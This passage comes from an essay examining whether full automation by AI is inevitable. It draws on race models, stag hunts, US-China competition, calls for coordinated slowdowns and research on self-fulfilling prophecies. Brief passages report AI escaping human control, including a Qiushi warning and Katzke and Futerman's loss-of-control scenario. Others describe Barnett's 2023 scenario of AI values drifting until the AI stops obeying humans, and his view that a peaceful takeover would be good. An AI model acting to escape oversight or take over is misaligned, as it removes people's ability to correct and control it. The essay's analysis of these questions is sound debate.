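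The replaceability formula, *d* = (1 − *r*) × *g*, can describe how rivals react when one company speeds up. Here *g* is the time the company's own work would save, *r* is its replaceability, and *d* is how much sooner full automation arrives because of the company. If the company provokes its rivals into working harder, they would do less without it, so *r* is negative. For example, if *g* is 20 days and *r* is −50%, then *d* is 30 days, which is 10 days more than the company's own work would save.

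A seller of RL environments mostly takes business from other sellers, so its *r* is probably positive. A laboratory that takes the lead is more likely to provoke its rivals into speeding up. Mechanize may have both effects, because when one laboratory buys better environments, its competitors have a reason to buy them too.

Rivals' reactions can also do harm without changing the date of full automation. Suppose a new competitor makes the leading laboratory skip a month of safety tests to keep its planned release date. Automation comes no sooner, so *d* is zero, but the model is more dangerous. A company therefore can't show that it does little harm just by showing that *d* is small.

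### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

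If the winning team chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

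s = μ / (e × n),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so loses less on average by making its own AI unsafe.

The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
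|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees another team close behind will cut them too. More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

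The model is highly simplified. It assumes that teams choose only once and cannot wait or make agreements, and that the first AI determines the entire outcome. It also assumes that cutting precautions always saves time, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that poor security can delay a developer.

Even so, the model shows a gap in step 4 of the founders' argument, which says that anyone's choice affects only when full automation comes. The AI's arrival is inevitable in the model, but the chance of disaster in the table ranges from zero to two-thirds, depending on how many teams compete, how hostile they are and what they know.

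### Races between states

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to two states that compete for a dangerous military technology. They added luck, so the state with the higher score does not always win. State *i*, with score *k*ᵢ, beats state *j* with probability

e^(m kᵢ) / (e^(m kᵢ) + e^(m kⱼ)),

where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant. The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. If *m* is 6, the chance is 65%, and if *m* is 50, it is 99%.

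Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because cutting corners then improves the chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

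The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The American programme continued anyway, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The case was chosen to illustrate the model, so it does not test it, but it shows that a country can race hard against a rival that is far behind.

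Being first to full automation probably matters less than being first to a superweapon, because several companies or countries could adopt the machines at the same time. But if AI becomes superintelligent along the way, a lead of a few months might matter much more.

### When waiting is the best choice

A simple game lets players refuse to build, which neither of these models allows. Two developers each decide whether to build a risky AI now or wait, and the table shows how much one of them gains in each case.

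| | The rival waits | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

If the rival waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4*q* on average and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so waiting is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each developer does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make.

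If the payoff for building alone rises from 3 to 5, building is worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from waiting, whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore build and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so waiting makes sense only if an enforceable agreement or something else changes the payoffs.

Hastening does more harm in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, because it can lead a rival to build when it would otherwise have waited. Suppose the rival thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer will wait. Waiting is then worth 3.2 to the rival and building 2.8, so it waits. If the developer then orders a huge data centre and the rival lowers its estimate to 60%, waiting is worth 2.4 and building 2.6, so the rival builds too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would have built anyway, as the founders assume.

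#### Which game is AI?

The answer depends largely on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with winning. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, compares a lone builder with a developer that waits while its rival waits too. If building has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, it pays only when

(1 − p) × W > p × D,

where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, building alone pays until the risk reaches 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Above the limit, the game is a stag hunt.

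The essay assumes that nothing is gained or lost while both sides wait. A player who expects AI to prevent many deaths will accept more risk before choosing to wait. Barnett probably thinks both sides would do better by building than by waiting. If so, there is no dilemma for an agreement to solve. He needs the claim that a race makes restraint futile only to persuade people who would rather wait.

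*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to take full precautions. Some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas imply that both must race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

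If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore makes restraint easier. But if racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the catastrophe must be nearly three times as bad as winning is good before the two states can rely on mutual trust.

Some economists model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma by leaving out the risk of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores each country by its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety must therefore lower its score, because safety does not count towards it. This fairly describes a government that thinks only about relative power. Root (2026) added shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that they could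 create conditions for cooperation.

A high shared risk makes restraint possible only if both players believe the risk is high, and they may disagree. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 1%, the cautious player may be in a stag hunt while its rival has strong reason to build.

### Would a country that abstains fall behind?

The argument that a race makes restraint futile is strongest for countries. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind. If two countries start level, and one automates and grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 2%, the first economy will be eleven times as large after ten years. It could then spend 2% of its output on its armed forces and match the military budget of the other country spending 22%. The country that didn't automate might keep its jobs for a decade but then have to accept whatever its rival demanded.

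*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two arguments that make the danger look more immediate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind might never catch up, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated.

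These are good reasons for a country not to give up AI permanently and on its own, but much weaker reasons against a short delay or a limit that applies to both sides. If the second country automated one year late and then grew just as fast as its rival, its economy would be about a fifth smaller. These reasons also don't show that any particular company must hurry. If Mechanize closed and other American sellers supplied the same laboratories, the United States would hardly fall behind China.

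*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers the military argument by reasoning from its assumptions. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all others, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the system was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could check that the other was complying, which makes the race a stag hunt.

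They also describe a case in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cared only about national survival would then build superintelligence. Their argument therefore works only if one country's restraint makes the other's likely enough.

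Katzke and Futerman's argument is also less effective against the founders, whose argument is mainly about economic growth. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could monitor a superintelligence project because it would be separate from ordinary business. Full automation would be spread through the whole economy, so a treaty against it would forbid things companies want to do every day.

#### The United States and China

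China does not seem close to overtaking the United States in computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it suggests that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead.

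Better methods would gradually make up for fewer chips. At the rates of improvement cited earlier, threefold to sixtyfold a year, a model that needs all of Colossus 2 today could be trained at Horinger eight months to two and a half years from now. A long pause by America alone would therefore be much riskier than a short one.

A large lead may not make the other side careful, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a state that is behind in a risky technology. If the two states are only moderately hostile, the weaker one uses the technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result, a wider gap reduces the danger when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

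American progress may also help China directly. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge and that the competition has no end point. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, speeding up or slowing down American work would do the same to Chinese work.

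Chinese officials may also take the danger seriously enough to slow down if their rivals did, as in a stag hunt. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leading country to slow down, so the essay is weaker evidence than inspections or limits on Chinese companies would be.

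Some Americans have an interest in describing the contest as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the claim to oppose regulation in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The companies' motives don't make the claim false. Roussel and colleagues note that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. But one company's ambition is weak evidence that the Chinese state would refuse a joint limit.

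### Taking part without hastening

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the belief that others will build AI anyway. It describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument supports taking part in AI development but not hastening it. In 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

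The argument resembles the one the older chemist put to George, but it has an advantage because a careful developer would do the work differently from its replacement. It could discover better safety methods, show rivals that precautions are affordable, or have more influence over laws.

Anthropic is also one more competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 50% if teams know only their own capability. The model assumes that the new team would cut corners like the others, so we can't conclude from it that Anthropic has made matters worse. But a careful company has to do enough good to outweigh the pressure it puts on everyone else, and that pressure grows if it needs the best models to stay influential.

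### Attempts to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on ways to do so. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that carrying out the agreement would be harder. Critics replied that government limits might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

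Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two companies that cared only about profit could slow down without government intervention. In their model, the companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If either company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high, and at intermediate levels either can happen.

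Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and by 10% if both slowed to the pace of safety research. They would prefer to slow down together only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 10%. Most people would find a 5% risk intolerable, but these companies would accept it because they count only their own losses. Even above 10%, each might be tempted to pull ahead and take the other's customers.

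Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide their internal models, because a company that breaks it can build a longer lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* instead finds that knowing more about teams' capabilities increases the danger, but the teams in its model can only cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival holding back can hold back too. Openness is therefore most useful when companies also have a way to slow down together.

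#### A limit on perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to do tasks, with lower scores being better. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki admitted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and each promise not to pass one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

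On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In their statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI), they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They want to control the pace of development rather than end it, and the companies would have to decide together when the safeguards were good enough to continue.

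Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, which gives models many of their practical abilities. Kaplan also argues that laboratories could game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

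Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports the objection. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models did. If leading laboratories followed the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow less than that once the cap made other methods more valuable. Mechanize could gain from such a cap, because laboratories would want more RL environments.

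#### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could help the signatories trust one another, but a company that slowed down would still have no promise that Google or a Chinese rival would do the same.

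## Does calling automation inevitable help to make it so?

A company that expects its rivals to race has little reason to wait, so people who predict a race can help to start one. Likewise, if enough engineers, investors and governments believe full automation is coming whatever they do, they may build it, fund it or stop trying to limit it. Researchers have good evidence that predictions can help to bring about what they predict, but hardly any that predictions of full automation do so.

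### What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling

Merton (1948) illustrated the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and because no bank can repay everyone at once, it fails. Their withdrawals have made "the originally false conception come true". The people who started the rumour can then point to the failure as proof that they were right all along. By contrast, astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit.

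Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made the definition stricter by requiring that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that some of those involved wrongly think their belief only described the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it. He also allows for beliefs that are arbitrary rather than false. This suits the debate about automation because nobody can check whether full automation was already certain in 2025, but we can ask what people would have done if they had thought it avoidable.

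A belief that full automation is inevitable could affect four groups of people.

| Who believes it | What they might do | What would show that the belief mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Join companies that automate work | Engineers accept such jobs more often after reading that automation is inevitable than similar engineers who have not read it |
| Investors | Pay for chips and data centres | Similar companies raise more money when they describe their success as certain |
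| Voters and officials | Stop trying to limit AI | People support limits less once someone persuades them that automation is coming anyway |
| Rival developers and governments | Give up on mutual restraint | Records show that one of them dropped a limit because it expected no restraint from the others |

Experiments in other fields show that such effects can be large. Biggs reports that patients who wrongly believed they had received an effective painkiller felt 0.85 standard deviations less pain than untreated patients. When researchers persuaded teachers early in the school year that certain pupils had unusual promise, 63% of those pupils scored above the median for other pupils in a later IQ test.

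Outside experiments, people's beliefs are often correct. Teachers, for example, usually judge their pupils accurately. Even bank runs seldom work as they do in Merton's story. Biggs found little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks, including in the Chicago panic of 1932, when the story is set. The founders could fairly say that their prediction also just reads the facts correctly.

In another experiment that Biggs describes, visitors to a music website could see how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers secretly reversed the rankings, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular. The worst songs gained listeners and the best lost them, but over time the very best climbed back up. If technologies behave like songs, a false belief can change which ones people adopt first and for how long, but it doesn't determine which they end up with.

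### Technologies that improved as people expected

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie looked for self-fulfilling beliefs in the history of nuclear missiles, which became far more accurate during the Cold War in what looked like natural progress. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he showed that engineers, above all Charles Stark Draper's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked hard to persuade the armed forces that extreme accuracy was possible and worth the money. Companies that made navigation systems for airliners used the same basic method, tracking a vehicle's movements with gyroscopes and other sensors. But once their systems were accurate enough for airlines, they concentrated on making them cheaper and more reliable. MacKenzie concluded that a technology keeps improving in one direction partly because people expect it to and stand to gain if it does.

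This is good evidence that guidance technology had no single natural path. It is weaker evidence that people's expectations shaped the technology, because air forces and airlines wanted different things and would probably have paid for them whatever they expected.

MacKenzie also discussed Moore's law, a clearer case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on the trend, so the makers of chips, materials and machinery knew what they would need to have ready and when. A chip company that planned for slower progress expected to lose customers to rivals that kept to the schedule. Moore came to think that his prediction had helped to drive the progress it described.

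By Biggs's definition, Moore's law is closer to a convention like driving on the left, because engineers understood that a shared target helped them keep pace. But belief alone couldn't sustain that pace. By the time the industry gave up its international roadmap in 2016, the yearly gain in microprocessor performance had fallen to a few per cent. Companies still wanted the old pace, but ever smaller components were difficult and expensive to produce.

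Other researchers in the sociology of expectations, the study of how predictions shape technology, have described how promises turn into obligations. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente identified a cycle in which engineers promise a result to win support, their sponsors accept the promise, and the engineers then have to deliver it. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), the technology researcher danah boyd describes a related idea from Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA. Teams there treated planned missions as certain to happen, which helped them work together and cope with uncertain budgets. This shared belief organised years of work, but the missions that Messeri and Vertesi studied never flew.

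### Engineers and investors

#### The hiring notice

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable, then invite readers to apply for a job at Mechanize. Drago argues that because few people can improve the best AI systems, the company needs engineers to believe that automation is coming anyway. He calls this belief the "most effective recruiting tactic" of automation's supporters. He compares the founders to John Calvin, who kept preaching even though he taught that God had already decided whom to save.

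But the hiring notice doesn't show that the founders doubt their own claim, because they can expect full automation eventually and still recruit people to bring it about sooner. Calvin's followers similarly saw a reason to preach, since they thought God used preaching to reach the people he had chosen.

The claim that full automation is inevitable may be meant for engineers who have doubts. It could help to recruit them by suggesting that staying away would protect nobody, though it gives enthusiasts less reason to join. Biggs notes that Marxists and free-market economists have both combined a prediction with a call to action, and he thinks the combination motivates people even though it looks contradictory.

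Nobody seems to have tested whether calling automation inevitable motivates AI engineers. A company could test this by sending similar candidates two versions of a job advertisement, one with the claim and one without, and comparing how many applied. Without such a test, high salaries and interesting problems explain Mechanize's recruiting at least as well. Famous predictions don't always change careers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better, but American hospitals went on to offer more training posts in radiology.

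#### Money spent on a prediction

Calling automation inevitable seems more likely to have an effect through investors. According to boyd, venture capitalists and the US National Science Foundation want people who ask them for money to describe the future as certain. If so, people who express doubt may raise less, and the companies that survive will tend to be run by people who sound sure. boyd is an experienced observer, but is reporting an impression rather than a measurement.

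In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech from October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that AI would improve enormously and that the leading laboratories were "putting our money down on this prediction" (Clark, 2025). He said they were spending tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure for training AI that year, and he expected hundreds of billions the next. He saw no technical obstacles "as long as we give it the resources it needs", which means that the progress he predicted depends on people continuing to pay.

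Beliefs about investments can be self-fulfilling for a while even when they are absurd. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised Americans a 50% return in 45 days and paid early investors with later investors' money. Biggs reports that the sums people invested quadrupled every month until July, when about 20,000 people joined. The scheme collapsed soon afterwards.

Unlike Ponzi, AI laboratories use the money to buy chips and train models that work. Even if investors lose most of it, the data centres will remain, as the railways did after Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. But investors who feel misled may stay away for years, as funders did in the AI winters. Exaggerated confidence could hasten full automation or delay it.

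### Do people warm to what they cannot avoid?

Psychologists have tested whether people like an outcome more when they think it is likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the American presidential election of 2000. They varied how likely each candidate's victory appeared and asked how desirable it would be. Democrats and Republicans liked a candidate's victory more when it seemed more likely, even if he belonged to the other party. In a second study, 203 students rated rises and cuts in tuition fees. Those with a strong stake in the outcome also liked a change more when it seemed more likely, even if it would cost them money.

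Later experiments found that a small amount of doubt can have the opposite effect. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. They told one group that the government would definitely lower the limits, and another that it would do so if officials voted for the change, which they probably would. They told a third group nothing about a new law.

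Students who thought the change was certain viewed it more favourably than those who had heard nothing about a law (a standardised effect of 0.26, where zero means no difference). Those who thought it was only probable viewed it less favourably (−0.18). Both effects were larger among students who drove often (0.41 and −0.40), while those who seldom drove hardly reacted.

In a second experiment, Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. People who thought the American ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than it did to people who read about the ban in India. It mattered more if there was even a small chance that officials would reject the American ban. Based on a calculation from the published statistics, the combination of certainty and country accounted for about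 9% of the variation in answers that other factors did not explain.

These studies are small, with about 25 people in each group in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and several results only just passed or narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They are also hard to reconcile with the election study, in which people came to see the likelier result more favorably even though it wasn't certain. Perhaps people resist a probable loss of freedom more than a probable election defeat.

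Laurin later found similar behaviour outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) covers a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people justified the change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before. If people react similarly to AI, they may accept automation much more once it has happened, whatever anyone predicted beforehand.

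The speed limit and phone experiments suggest that calling automation inevitable could backfire. Only people who completely believe the claim should become more accepting of automation. Barnett and colleagues themselves write that delay or regulation may be possible, and readers who notice this might resist harder. Losing a livelihood is also much worse than driving more slowly, and Laurin and colleagues allow that people may refuse to accept some changes, however certain those changes are.

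### Voters and officials

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether believing that AI is inevitable makes people less willing to regulate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came fairly close. It surveyed people on whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences were and whether it needed regulation, but not on whether they thought anyone could stop AI.

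The experiment closest to this question is in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI. So a short message can change what people want the government to do about AI, but these messages worked by making AI look better, not inevitable.

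A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that full automation is certain, another that it is probable and a third that it is avoidable, give all three the same account of its benefits and harms, and ask which laws they support. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small but could decide a close vote.

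Many Americans expect AI to spread but still want more control over it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes the public as anxious about AI and convinced that its expansion is all but inevitable. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that 60% would oppose data centres in their communities. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), voters consistently preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

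These polls show that the public hasn't given up, but not how much more people would resist if nobody had told them that AI was unstoppable. Some people do seem resigned. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) analysed online discussions and found contributors who thought medical AI was bound to spread and who talked about adapting to its risks rather than reducing them. Their belief may have caused their resignation, or they may have already felt powerless and expressed that by calling the spread of AI inevitable.

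#### What senators heard

The best evidence on officials comes from the US Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both compared AI to a genie that nobody could put back in its bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, likened AI development to a gold rush and said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that Blumenthal treated laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI as impossible because he believed AI was inevitable.

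Senators and companies used the same language at the hearings, but this doesn't show that the senators learned it from the companies. Booker used the genie metaphor at an earlier hearing than Dally did. Blumenthal also continued to support regulation, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models. He may have ruled out a pause because he thought it impossible, but that belief left him free to support other regulation.

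*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that accelerationists use claims of inevitability to reject regulation, people who fear extinction use them to demand central control, and some academic critics use them to dismiss reform as futile. On this account, these claims affect which policies people consider more than whether they want any policy at all.

### Rivals who expect no restraint

Merton had already applied his idea to rival states. If two governments believe that war between them is inevitable, each treats the other's defences as preparations for attack and builds up its own. The weapons and mistrust then help to cause the war. AI developers could follow the same pattern, because a developer in the stag hunt waits only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait. A prediction that nobody will wait could push the developer's estimate below two-thirds.

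The atomic bomb is a partial example. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and fear of a German bomb was a main reason for the American project. But by 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb in time to use in the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The mistaken belief that Germany would soon have a bomb had helped produce an American one. Other countries would probably have built one eventually, so the belief may have changed only who built the first bomb and when, though both mattered a great deal in 1945.

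No public record shows a laboratory dropping a safety limit because it believed restraint was hopeless. The laboratory heads who called for a slowdown in September 2026 evidently thought they might still persuade their rivals.

Merton doubted that telling people the truth would be enough to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy such as a bank run. Depositors needed a reason not to fear one another's panic. Some American states insured bank deposits in the 1920s, and researchers estimate that this halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of a run. Inspections could similarly give each AI developer better grounds for trusting the others to wait.

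### A small company and the heads of large ones

Mechanize's essay probably has little effect by itself. Suppose it persuaded five engineers to join who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, and that all 35 people at the company contributed equally. The middle estimate is that a year of Mechanize's work brings full automation forward by nine hours, so those five would account for about 77 minutes. The argument was also already widespread. Drago writes that he had heard it "too many times to count", often from well-meaning people.

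The heads of large laboratories have a much bigger audience, including the investors and governments whose decisions matter most. Sam Altman wrote in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that "This technological revolution is unstoppable." In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei called progress in AI "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". If such statements led investors to raise their yearly spending of $300 billion by 1%, laboratories would have another $3 billion, twice the price Google discussed for its deal with Mechanize.

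But these leaders generally make a weaker claim than Mechanize does. Amodei added that people could change the order in which developers build things and how society uses them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Clark wants the public to force laboratories to publish data on jobs and safety, and thinks the rest of the world deserves a vote on what happens. Someone persuaded by them might stop hoping for a permanent ban but would still have reason to support regulation.

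They can also change their minds. Amodei was calling for a slowdown less than 18 months after he described the forces behind AI as too powerful to stop. Progress may still be unstoppable in the long run, but he evidently thought people could choose its speed.

### Do the founders believe it because they need to?

One critic of the essay accused the founders of rationalisation, meaning that clever people who do harmful work find clever reasons to think well of themselves. He cited a 2023 comment in which Matthew Barnett thought it somewhat likely that AI would take over most work, that people would hand it power while keeping the official titles, and that its values would slowly drift until it stopped obeying humans. Barnett said this would be very bad. He put the chance of it no higher than 50%, mainly because he thought people might use AI to foresee the danger and prevent it. The critic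 complained that the 2025 essay left out those reasons for thinking the future open.

Barnett replied that his views had changed less than this suggested. He still largely agreed with the scenario but said he had described it badly by not separating violent transfers of power from peaceful ones. He objected mainly to the violent kind, and quoted another of his comments from 2023, which had already called a peaceful takeover good. Another participant said the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize, so the company could not be the reason for them.

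Barnett's reply largely answers the charge that he changed his values to suit his business. It doesn't explain why the essay leaves out the ways of preventing harm that he once considered important. The omission may be innocent, because the essay is about whether machines will do all the work, and someone can think that inevitable while believing that people can still prevent a disaster afterwards.

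The timing doesn't rule out rationalisation either. People may adopt a belief honestly, found a company because of it and then find it hard to reconsider. Experiments by Kay and Laurin suggest that someone may also decide first that automation is inevitable and then come to see it as good. That could happen to a person with no money at stake.

The essay argues at length that full automation is inevitable and only briefly that it would be beneficial, which some readers took as a sign of a guilty conscience. But Barnett has defended the benefits at length elsewhere, and writers often spend most of their space on whatever they expect readers to doubt.

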